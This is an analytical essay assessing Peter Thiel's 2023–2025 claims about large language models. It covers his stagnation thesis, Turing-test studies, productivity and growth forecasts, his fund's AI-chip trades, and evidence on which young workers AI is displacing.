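# Peter Thiel on large language models and the economic significance of AI, 2023–2025

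## Thiel's stagnation thesis and what he means by AI

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He also invested early in Facebook and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has talked at length in interviews about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language. He thinks they are a major breakthrough but doubts they are big enough to fix what he believes is wrong with the economy. He stands to gain if AI companies do well, which is a reason to give his doubts about the technology more weight than his praise.

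Thiel's doubts stem from an argument he has made publicly since 2011, usually called the stagnation thesis, that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He told The Free Press, an American news site, in 2023 that the word "technology" in 1970 covered computers but also new medicines, rockets, supersonic aircraft and the green revolution in agriculture. Today it mostly means information technology, which Thiel takes as a sign that only that field is still advancing. He calls what remains a "narrow cone of progress". He describes the split as one between bits (computing and software) and atoms (energy, transport, medicine and other physical technology). Founders Fund once opened its manifesto with the best-known version of the complaint: "We wanted flying cars. Instead, we got 140 characters."

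### The evidence for a slowdown

Thiel argues mostly by example, and the examples vary in quality. His best is supersonic flight. He told The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, in 2026 that ships, then trains, then cars and planes kept getting faster from the 16th century to the 20th, but that the Concorde retired in 2003 with no successor. His claim that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved no new reactor design in 50 years is wrong if taken literally. The commission has certified several, including the Westinghouse AP1000, and two AP1000s now run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It is true, however, that American utilities have ordered very few new reactors since the 1970s. He also told The Free Press that there had been "zero progress on dementia in 40 or 50 years". That was roughly fair when he said it, though later in 2023 US regulators gave full approval to lecanemab,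 a drug that modestly slows early Alzheimer's disease.

Thiel recognizes that examples can't settle how fast a whole society is progressing, since it is hard to weigh a missing reactor against a smoother iPhone. He looks at living standards instead. If technology means doing more with less, then fast progress should raise people's incomes, and each generation should live clearly better than the one before. In October 2024, he told the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that the average millennial is having a harder time than their boomer parents did at the same age.

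Labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, offers a more direct test. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, and roughly half as fast from 1973 to the mid-1990s. At the slower rate, output per hour takes about 50 years to double instead of 25. The slowdown therefore began when Thiel says it did. Computers were spreading through offices during those slow decades, which is probably the part of the record that best supports his thesis.

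The productivity figures don't identify the cause of slow growth, though. Output per hour can grow slowly because useful inventions have become scarce, but also because oil prices jump, firms invest less, or more people work in jobs that machines have barely changed. Thiel points out that a waiter or a kindergarten teacher does much the same work as a century ago.

In *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), Hans Jochen Scholl of the University of Washington argues that Thiel's thesis rests on a romantic idea of progress. Thiel expects breakthroughs to be large, sudden and physical. Scholl replies that most inventions recombine older ones (the smartphone joined telephony, microprocessors, GPS and the internet) and that small advances accumulate until they reorganise entire systems. He also rejects the distinction between bits and atoms, since software now shapes logistics,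 energy use, farming and drug discovery. He agrees with Thiel, however, that institutions have become slow and averse to risk.

Thiel responds to this kind of objection by arguing that progress has to show up in something measurable. He told The Harvard Salient that people can choose any measure they like, such as plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head, and he suspects that those who appeal to unmeasurable gains secretly agree with him. This argument has some force against Scholl, who lists the ways digital technology has changed life but never estimates how much richer it has made anyone. But the suspicion is unfair as a general rule, because a free map on a phone is worth something to its user even though it adds almost nothing to measured output.

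Thiel's generational comparison has a worse problem, which is that it doesn't isolate the effect of technology. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he explains the troubles of the young largely by student debt, which he puts at $300 billion in 2000 and around $2 trillion now, and by house prices that outran incomes because "not enough was built". These failures of housing policy and university finance would make a 30-year-old poorer than her parents even in a country where technology was advancing rapidly. The productivity slowdown is therefore better evidence for the stagnation thesis than the comparison he prefers.

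### Why he thinks progress slowed

When asked what caused the stagnation, Thiel usually says the question is "over-determined", meaning that several explanations would each be sufficient. His libertarian answer is regulation. He told the Hoover Institution that if the government had regulated video games the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, everyone would still be playing Pong. He also blames schools and universities, and he sees some truth in the economist Tyler Cowen's view that earlier generations made the easy discoveries and left only the hard ones.

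Thiel resists that last explanation because he thinks it excuses scientists too easily. His favourite argument against them is a calculation. He estimates that the world has about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average researcher achieves 99% less. The arithmetic is correct if his estimate is, but it doesn't establish who is to blame for the decline. Cowen's theory would predict the same decline, because if discoveries get harder, each one takes more people.

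Thiel prefers to blame a change in how science works and who does it. He says the wartime atomic bomb project at Los Alamos took a free market of scientists and scaled it up with government money, which worked but led to bureaucracy in the long run. In the 1950s and 1960s, an official at the Pentagon's research agency could simply fund 20 people he thought brilliant. Formal applications and peer review replaced that in the 1970s, and eccentric scientists lost out. Thiel says that only about 2% of grants from the National Institutes of Health now go to scientists under 40. He also says that science became "feminized", but offers no evidence beyond a general association of women with caution.

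Thiel sees fear as the underlying cause of the stagnation. He argues that nuclear weapons made people fear that science might be a trap humanity was building for itself, and that society responded, half-consciously, by slowing down. He told the Hoover Institution that he had come to think this explanation was very important. He is more torn about the slowdown than his reputation suggests, since he concedes that a faster-moving world might have blown itself up by now.

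Thiel's account of how the bomb led to the slowdown is shaky as history. The bomb dates from 1945 and the slowdown from about 1970, and he explains the delay by supposing that cultural change starts in childhood, with boomers raised on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin. He also argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real job is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, after India used transferred reactor technology to build the bomb it tested in 1974. The commission did open in January 1975, but Congress created it mainly to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. A single agency had handled both until then.

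Which cause Thiel blames for stagnation affects what one should expect from AI. If ideas have become harder to find, AI could help by finding more of them. But if regulators or a frightened public are holding ideas back, the new ones will be held up too.

### Why he disliked the word "AI"

For years Thiel avoided the subject of AI. He told The Spectator that "AI" was a buzzword. He describes replacing every "AI" with "computers" in a 2016 report on AI from the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council and finding that the text read the same. In his view, the term could mean the next generation of computers or the last one.

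Thiel sometimes summarizes the AI debate of the 2010s through two books. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Thiel takes from it the idea of AI as a godlike mind far beyond any human. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. Thiel reads Lee as saying that the godlike mind is a Silicon Valley fantasy and that real AI is machine learning applied to huge collections of data, useful above all for surveillance. On this reading, China will win because it has fewer scruples about collecting the data. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, according to a transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, Thiel said that OpenAI then achieved something that fitted neither picture, a machine that could pass the Turing test. A computer passes the test if people conversing with it can't tell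 it from a human. He said researchers had treated this as the holy grail for 60 or 70 years, but everyone had forgotten about it in the decade before it happened.

The contrast is somewhat too neat. Bostrom was writing about where AI might eventually lead and what could go wrong, so a chatbot in 2022 doesn't refute him. Lee was roughly right about the method, since LLMs are machine learning applied to an enormous collection of data. But neither book prepared readers for this method, applied to text, to produce fluent conversation first.

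Thiel opened his answer at Aspen by saying that he hesitates to talk about AI because on many points "I would have been very wrong two, three years ago". He didn't list those points, but one may have been about language. He went on to say that a couple of years earlier he would have been tempted to follow the linguist Noam Chomsky and name language as what sets humans apart from other animals.

### Whether LLMs pass the Turing test

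Thiel dates AI's passing of the Turing test to late 2022 or early 2023, which is too early. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators chatted with one hidden partner and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-3.5 to be human in 5% to 20% of games, depending on its instructions. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple hand-written rules, was judged human in 22%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was judged human in 49.7% with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people.

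By the time Thiel said at Aspen that the Turing test "pretty clearly is passed now", the case for that claim was stronger but still arguable. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that after five-minute conversations, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passes if it only has to be judged human half the time, but not if it has to be judged human as often as people are.

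Stronger evidence came from testing GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, in the three-party set-up Alan Turing described in 1950, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side and must pick the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of a 2026 paper by the same two researchers, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real people it was up against. That rate depended heavily on a prompt telling the model to adopt a particular character, and it fell to 36% without one.

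Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, arguing that Turing never set a five-minute limit and that short games favour the machine. They let interrogators in New Zealand take as long as they wanted, and 36 out of 37 correctly identified the computer. For comparison, they also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 out of 37 interrogators got it right. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and it was told to write in formal language, while the prompt that worked for GPT-4.5 asked for a shy young person who uses slang. Interrogators in their study also weren't correct more often in longer games, which weakens the idea that time limits explain the earlier passes, although a link would have been hard to detect with only one wrong answer in the computer game. Temtsin and colleagues also report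 that Jones and Bergen later extended their games to 15 minutes, and interrogators facing GPT-5 with a persona still picked out the machine only 41% of the time.

A Finnish experiment bears more directly on the dispute, because it combined a recent model with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since Finnish makes up little of the training data for such models and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. They also had the model write its own role prompt, which answers the complaint that researchers do the clever part. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided, in games that lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Judges who relied on slang and colloquial grammar as signs of a human did worse than chance. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest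 ability to spot the machine, but not a success rate close to 36 out of 37.

Researchers have since moved on to harder versions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell the system from the author. They chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

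Thiel was right about LLMs passing the Turing test but about two years early on the date, at least if passing means holding up in the three-party game. Benjamin Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is rather than how intelligent it is, because the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make. The prompt with which GPT-4 fooled its interrogators in 2024 told it to be "pretty bad at math". Thiel moves quickly from the Turing test to ranking LLMs with the internet of the late 1990s, but passing the test doesn't justify that comparison.

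## As big as the internet in 1999, but perhaps not enough to end stagnation

Thiel's estimate of how much LLMs matter rose in the year or so after ChatGPT's launch and has barely moved since. In February 2023 he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that the technology was probably the biggest event in tech since the iPhone. In the transcript, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (Hewitt, 2023), he says that the media always overstates such things but may not be exaggerating much this time. He adds that a "complete world revolution" would be on a very different scale.

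By June 2024 Thiel rated LLMs more highly than before, putting them "roughly on the scale of the Internet" at Aspen, according to VoiceTube. At the All-In Summit that September, he compared AI to the internet in 1999 and said he expected the transformation to take 20 years, not six months, according to a summary on the website TubeGraph. A month later, a Hoover Institution interviewer asked him whether ChatGPT was a turning point as important as 1945. Thiel replied that "in the computer world" it was on a par with the internet in the late 1990s. He was comparing it with other advances in computing, the one field he thinks never stopped advancing, rather than with the atomic bomb.

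Thiel still compared AI to the internet in June 2025. As Bove (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel dumped Nvidia and invested $45 million into Microsoft and Apple*, he told the New York Times that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but "less than the total transformation of our society". In December 2025 he told The Spectator that he didn't think AI was big enough to solve the US budget deficit. He also said that a society with no other source of growth would be out of its mind to refuse AI.

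Thiel's comparison with 1999 implies that LLMs will eventually matter about as much as the internet, and separately that it is hard to make money from a technology everyone already knows will matter. He doesn't quantify the first claim, so any test of it has to start with the internet's effect on growth.

### What the internet added to growth

US output per hour grew about 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, double the pace of the previous two decades. This growth came as businesses bought cheap computers, connected them and reorganised their work around them. Annual growth then fell to about 1.5% until the pandemic.

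One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year for a decade would raise output per hour of work about 10.5% above what it would otherwise be, because 1.01 to the tenth power is about 1.105. The internet-era boom was larger, at about 1.5 extra points a year for nine years, which comes to about 14%.

That is a lot of money, but it is small next to the slowdown Thiel complains about. If output per hour had kept growing at its postwar rate of 2.8% after 1973, it would have been about 65% higher by 2023 than it was. A second boom the size of the first would cut that shortfall to about 45%. The internet didn't end the stagnation, so Thiel can consistently hold that LLMs are as big as the internet and may not end it either.

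The boom ended because a new technology mostly raises the level of output, and growth is faster only while that rise is under way. A warehouse that replaces paper records with a networked stock system ships more per worker each year while its staff learn to use it. After that, it stays more productive, but the system no longer adds to growth. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) that productivity growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis, and slowed most in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Smartphones and social networks spread after that and changed daily life enormously, but productivity grew slowly.

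Thiel makes a similar argument about politics. He told The Spectator that the tax cuts and deregulation of Reagan and Thatcher gave their economies a big lift that couldn't be repeated, and that globalisation under Clinton and Blair probably gave them another. But if globalisation caused some of the growth in the 1990s, as he suggests, the internet added less than the full 1.5 points, and his estimate that AI is "on par with the Internet" implies a smaller gain too.

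The comparison with the internet would fail if AI sped up invention, because growth could then keep rising instead of fading. The case for this relies on arguments about superintelligence, which Thiel mostly distrusts.

### Why being right about the internet lost people money

Thiel said at Aspen that 1999 was both the peak of the bubble and "the peak of clarity". Investors had understood that the internet would be the most important thing in the new century, but many of them still lost most of their money.

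His example is Amazon, which he calls the "no-brainer" investment of the time. Its shares fell 95%, from a peak of $113 in December 1999 to $5.50 in October 2001, and didn't return to that peak until the end of 2009. Thiel said that someone who bought at the peak and held until June 2024 would have made 25 times their money, or about 14% a year. The actual multiple was nearly 35, because Amazon's market value had just passed $2 trillion.

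The example also makes 1999 look better for investors than it was, because Amazon survived. Cisco made the routers and switches that carried internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares didn't regain that year's peak until December 2025. Customers needed its equipment, but investors had paid far too much for the company.

Cisco's history is relevant to Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. Thiel estimated at Aspen that Nvidia was making 80% to 85% of the money in AI. By September his claim was stronger, and The Edge Effect, a newsletter, quotes him as saying that Nvidia made 100% of the profits while everyone else lost money. Both figures are rough guesses, since the firms that manufactured Nvidia's chips and memory were profitable too. But he was right that the money had gone first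 to hardware, a business he says Silicon Valley investors no longer understand. He gets a pitch from a chip company every three or four years, has "no clue" how to judge it and never invests.

Thiel described the usual theory that hardware makes the money at first, then becomes a cheap commodity as profits move to software. He said that Nvidia's big technology customers want to design their own chips to avoid paying it a tenfold markup. (Nvidia's gross margin at the time was around 75%, which implies a price of about four times cost.) If only one of them succeeds, it does very well, but if they all do, chips become a commodity and nobody makes much from them, which gives each a reason to hesitate. He guessed that this would keep them stuck for a while and that Nvidia would go "from strength to strength".

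### What his fund's trades reveal

A few months later, Thiel's hedge fund acted on something like that guess. According to 13Radar's *Peter Thiel’s NVDA Holdings & Trades*, Thiel Macro first bought Nvidia shares in the last quarter of 2024, bought more in each of the next two quarters, and sold all 537,742 of them in the third quarter of 2025. The shares were worth roughly $100 million at the 30 September price and had made up close to 40% of the fund's portfolio, according to Sharecast News' *Peter Thiel unwinds his entire Nvidia stake* (2025). The fund also bought Apple and Microsoft shares, but its total holdings of US shares fell from $212 million to $74 million.

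Many commentators took the sale as a sign that Thiel thought AI was a bubble, and he has called AI "extremely bubbly", according to Bove. Bove also suggests that the fund's purchases favoured companies that could turn AI into consumer products. But *Thiel Macro Rebuilds an Eight-Name 13F Around Power and Amazon* (2026) notes that the fund reported no US shares for the two quarters before June 2026, so it had already sold its Apple and Microsoft shares by the end of 2025, before Bove's article came out.

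The fund has since changed course twice more. In June 2026 it held Amazon and a group of energy companies. *Peter Thiel Sold Every Utility Stock He Owned* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by the end of September it had replaced four electric utilities, worth $162 million in June, with a $161 million stake in a fund that tracks semiconductor companies. This made AI chips the largest holding of Thiel's fund, a year after it had supposedly given up on them. Within seven weeks the new stake had lost 23% of its value, while the utilities had risen by 7% to 12%.

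These trades are weak evidence of what he believes. They are known from 13F filings, quarterly reports in which large investment managers disclose their holdings of US-listed shares. The filings show what a fund held on the last day of the quarter, but not when it bought, what it paid or why it sold. They also leave out cash, private companies and most derivatives, so a sale might be part of a larger trade that the filings don't show. And $100 million was less than 1% of Thiel's fortune, much of which is in Palantir and in private companies held through Founders Fund.

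Even a complete record of Thiel's investments wouldn't show how important he thinks AI is. At most, a sale shows that the seller thinks the price is too high or needs the money elsewhere. Selling Amazon in December 1999, for example, would have been an excellent decision even for someone certain that online shopping would take over the world.

### The bubble, the boom and the deficit

When The Spectator asked in December 2025 whether the AI bubble was about to pop, Thiel described two outcomes. In the first, companies are building too many data centres and buying too many chips, and the returns on each new one shrink until the spending has to stop. He compared this to the 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed.

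In the second, AI automates office work, each data centre earns a high return, and companies want to build as many as they can. Thiel thinks this could be "quite inflationary". Data centres need a lot of electricity, but power generation can't expand quickly because it is part of the heavily regulated "world of atoms", so data centres would bid power away from other users. Companies would also borrow more to build, which could raise interest rates. His "placeholder" was that the boom would continue.

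The second outcome helps explain Thiel's pessimism about the deficit, which a rough calculation supports. The federal government collects taxes worth about 17% of GDP, and in the 2025 fiscal year it borrowed about another 6%. If AI added a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, the economy would end up 10.5% larger than it otherwise would have been. If taxes kept their share of the economy, the extra revenue would be about 1.8% of GDP, which would cover less than a third of the deficit even if the government spent none of it.

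Higher interest rates would then offset much of that gain. The government's debt to the public is about as large as a year's GDP, so each extra percentage point of interest costs about 1% of GDP a year once the Treasury has replaced its old bonds with new ones. An AI boom that raised both growth and interest rates by one point would leave the deficit only slightly smaller.

### How the economists' forecasts compare

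Economists' highest and lowest estimates of AI's economic contribution differ more than twentyfold. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gives one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work done in the US economy, and that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that 4.6% by about 14%, the total saving is 0.66%. His figure measures total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so the effect on output per hour would be somewhat larger.

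In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts a slightly larger boost. It expects the boost to peak in the early 2030s and then fade as firms finish adopting the technology, much as the internet's did. It also estimates that AI will reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the ten years to 2035, about 2% of the more than $20 trillion the government is on course to borrow.

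*Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD, gives a wide range of estimates, depending on how fast firms adopt AI and how much it can do. The AI company Anthropic gave an even higher estimate in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI, then assumed that the whole economy would adopt the models of 2025 within a decade. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate to about one percentage point a year to allow for tasks at which the model fails.

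| Estimate for the US | Extra growth per year | Total gain after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | about 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4% to 14% |
| Anthropic, revised | about 1 point | about 10.5% |
| Anthropic, original | 1.8 points | about 20% |
| Internet-era boom, for comparison | about 1.5 points | 14% (nine years) |

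Taken at face value, Thiel's supposedly deflating comparison is therefore optimistic. It implies a larger effect from AI than the other estimates here, except for Anthropic's original figure, which is higher, and the top of the OECD's range, which is about the same.

The lowest forecasts are probably too low. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots. Newer models can do far more of the work, so both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each should rise. Anthropic's method overestimates the gains, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, and the conversations don't show how long they spend checking the answers. Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring. Given these numbers, an effect as large as the internet's seems plausible, but firms would have to change how they work as well as buy access to a model.

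### What the latest figures can and can't settle

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is above the roughly 1.5% that was normal before the pandemic, but well below the 3% of the internet years and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, productivity growth hasn't reached the pace that Thiel's comparison would eventually require.

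It may be too early to expect AI to raise measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom started eight years later. Firms that adopt a new technology have to retrain staff and redesign their work, which takes hours now and brings benefits only later. The statistics can therefore understate productivity in the early years.

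The investment boom creates the opposite problem, because building a data centre counts as output straight away, whether or not anyone ever finds a profitable use for it. If that work produces more value per hour than the work it displaces, average productivity rises. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, which is different from getting more out of the same equipment. However, much of the spending on a data centre adds nothing to American output, because it goes on imported chips and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

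A growth rate of 2.1% could include a large contribution from AI software, partly hidden by the costs of adopting it, or almost none. Ordinary swings in the economy are big enough to account for the half-point or so of improvement since before the pandemic, and later revisions could erase some of it. Better evidence would come from comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't, after allowing for how much equipment each has bought. The clearest test would be a fall in data-centre construction. If output per hour kept growing quickly after the building stopped, something other than construction would have to be driving it, and the use of AI would be the leading explanation.

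## Which workers and thinkers AI threatens

Thiel holds the unusual view that AI seems to threaten people with mathematical talent more than people with verbal talent. In February 2024 Tyler Cowen asked him whether AI would cost the "wordcels" their influence, using internet slang for people whose talents are verbal, such as writers and pundits. Thiel expected the opposite. Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "seems much worse for the math people than the word people". A year earlier, when Hewitt asked him whether AI would displace people with verbal talent, he had said only that the worry was "somewhat overstated".

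Thiel had heard that within three to five years, AI models would be able to solve every problem in the US Math Olympiad, a contest for the country's best high-school mathematicians. He thinks society uses mathematics as a general test of ability, even for jobs that have little to do with it. Medical schools weed people out through physics and calculus, though he sees no need for a brain surgeon to factorise primes during an operation. As a strong young chess player, he thought society should test everyone on chess. He says chess lost its role as a test of ability after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and he expects the same to happen to mathematics once machines are better at it.

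This argument conflates what models can do, what earns people admission or prestige, and who keeps a job, which don't always change together. Schools still test arithmetic decades after calculators made it trivial, and an employer may replace a good writer with a mediocre machine because the machine costs almost nothing.

### What AI can do in mathematics

Thiel's deadline for the models fell between February 2027 and February 2029, which still looked ambitious in March 2025. Researchers at ETH Zurich had people grade leading models' answers to that year's US olympiad, which has six problems that each require a full written proof. Most models scored under 5%, and the best scored about 25%. By July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a model that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In spring 2026 the best models scored above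 95% on the new US paper. "All" the problems may have been slightly too strong, but the forecast came true for practical purposes nearly a year before his earliest date.

Models have since gone far beyond school contests. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude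 far outpaced me near the finish line".

Thiel claims that AI threatens people who are good at mathematics more than people who are good with words. But LLMs could write fluent prose well before they could do reliable arithmetic, so if matching a skill were enough to ruin the people who have it, writers would have been ruined first. The better argument for his ranking is that mathematics is easier to mark. A computer can check a proof or a numerical answer, so a company can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for each correct solution. Nobody has an equally reliable way to mark an essay, which gives some reason to expect machines to pull further ahead of people in mathematics than in writing.

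### Whether mathematics will lose its prestige

Thiel traces the prestige of mathematics to the French Revolution. He says people then believed that verbal ability ran in families but mathematical talent could turn up anywhere, so testing for mathematics was both meritocratic and egalitarian. There is some support for this account, since the École Polytechnique, which opened in Paris in 1794, chose its students by a mathematics exam.

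He has a more cynical explanation for why the Soviet Union gave medals to number theorists and chess grandmasters. He suggests that such people are "singularly clueless" about the world, so honoring them may have been a way to control everyone else. He offers no evidence for this, and at least one chess grandmaster is a counterexample. Garry Kasparov, the Soviet-trained champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, became one of Vladimir Putin's best-known opponents.

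The chess analogy is weak in other ways too. Chess thrived after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Players now train with programs that easily beat them, and Chess.com, the largest site for online play, passed 100 million members in 2022. Thiel could reply that he meant chess's authority as a measure of intelligence, not its popularity. But universities and employers weren't using chess to select people before 1997, so Deep Blue couldn't have stopped them.

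Calculus is a better test of his theory, because it is one of the requirements he complains about. By 1988 the program Mathematica could do most of the calculus in a first-year university course, but universities kept requiring it. An exam can still compare applicants as long as they take it without the machine. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics half of the SAT, the main American university entrance test. Dartmouth still announced in February 2024, the month of Thiel's interview, that applicants would have to submit test scores again, and Harvard followed in April.

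AI does more damage to work that students do unsupervised, much of which is written. An essay written at home no longer shows that the student can write. Hewitt told Thiel in 2023 that a colleague had just warned the faculty of Chapman University's law school about ChatGPT's effect on take-home tests and papers. In this respect, the credentials of word people look more vulnerable to AI than those of math people.

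Thiel's own theory of education also counts against his prediction. In a 2019 talk transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021), he says that elite universities, like the New York nightclub Studio 54, get their value from keeping people out. As evidence, he points out that Harvard and Stanford put classes online but don't give degrees to the people who take them. If he is right, a calculus requirement can survive without being useful, as long as it excludes enough applicants.

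Mathematics could still lose prestige more slowly. Over the past thirty years, much of its appeal to ambitious students has come from salaries in software and finance. If those jobs disappear, students will have less reason to study calculus.

### Which workers are losing out

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do or speed up. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 /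 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, with no matching rise in departures.

On the simpler measure that the paper now uses, the gap widened by four points in about a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the paper reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so comparing them with the 19% makes the rise look faster than it was.

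The young people losing out include both of Thiel's groups. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, names software developers and customer service representatives as the notable cases, and customer service is mostly talking and writing. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations and technology firms. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the update, reports that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, but has risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. A new programmer and a new copywriter both depend heavily on what they learned from books.

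Payroll data can't show that AI caused the gap, but a study of coding tools comes closer. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms that had passed a scheduled contract review, which gave them a chance to adopt such tools, with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower than at the waiting firms. Many firms didn't change the tools they used, so the effect on those that did was larger. Their technical hires fell from about 55 a quarter to 39, and their hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. Experiments find that AI speeds up novices the most, and a firm whose juniors each get more done may decide that it needs fewer of them.

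The evidence for Thiel's claim is strongest for young programmers. *Canaries* and the coding study suggest that senior programmers are doing fine. Demand for programmers as a whole may be growing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose more than 18% over a year, while all openings fell 4.3%.

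The figures for writers and translators are evidence against Thiel's view, though they are older and more limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, which is nearly the reverse of Thiel's ranking. But freelancers are the easiest workers to stop hiring, and machine-learning programmers were bound to do well in an AI boom because they build AI.

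When the clip of Thiel's remark resurfaced in 2026, Angelo (2026), in *Forget the STEM safety net*, linked it to New York Federal Reserve figures on unemployment by college major. Computer engineering had the second-highest rate, at 7.8%. But anthropology, which requires little math, had the highest, and aerospace engineering's rate was only 2.2%. Angelo also cites LinkedIn's finding that job postings mentioning "storytellers" had doubled in a year, though that may reflect a fashion in job titles more than a shortage of writers.

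AI may not explain all of the damage to young workers. The OECD (2026) notes that their position in rich countries began to worsen before LLMs arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap they found shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

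Even so, how experienced a worker is seems to be a better guide to the risk from AI than whether the work involves numbers or words. Thiel was right that a talent for mathematics would offer less protection than people assumed, but the studies don't support his claim that AI looks "much worse" for people who work with numbers than for people who work with words.

### Whether AI complements workers or replaces them

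Economists call a technology a complement if it makes workers' labour more valuable, and a substitute if it replaces that labour. Thiel used to argue that computers were complements. In a 2014 op-ed, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), he wrote that computers "are not substitutes for American labour". His example was PayPal, which was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud. When the company wrote software to catch the thieves, they changed tactics within an hour or two. PayPal then had the software flag suspicious transactions and left the final judgement to human analysts. Thiel says this kept the company in business.

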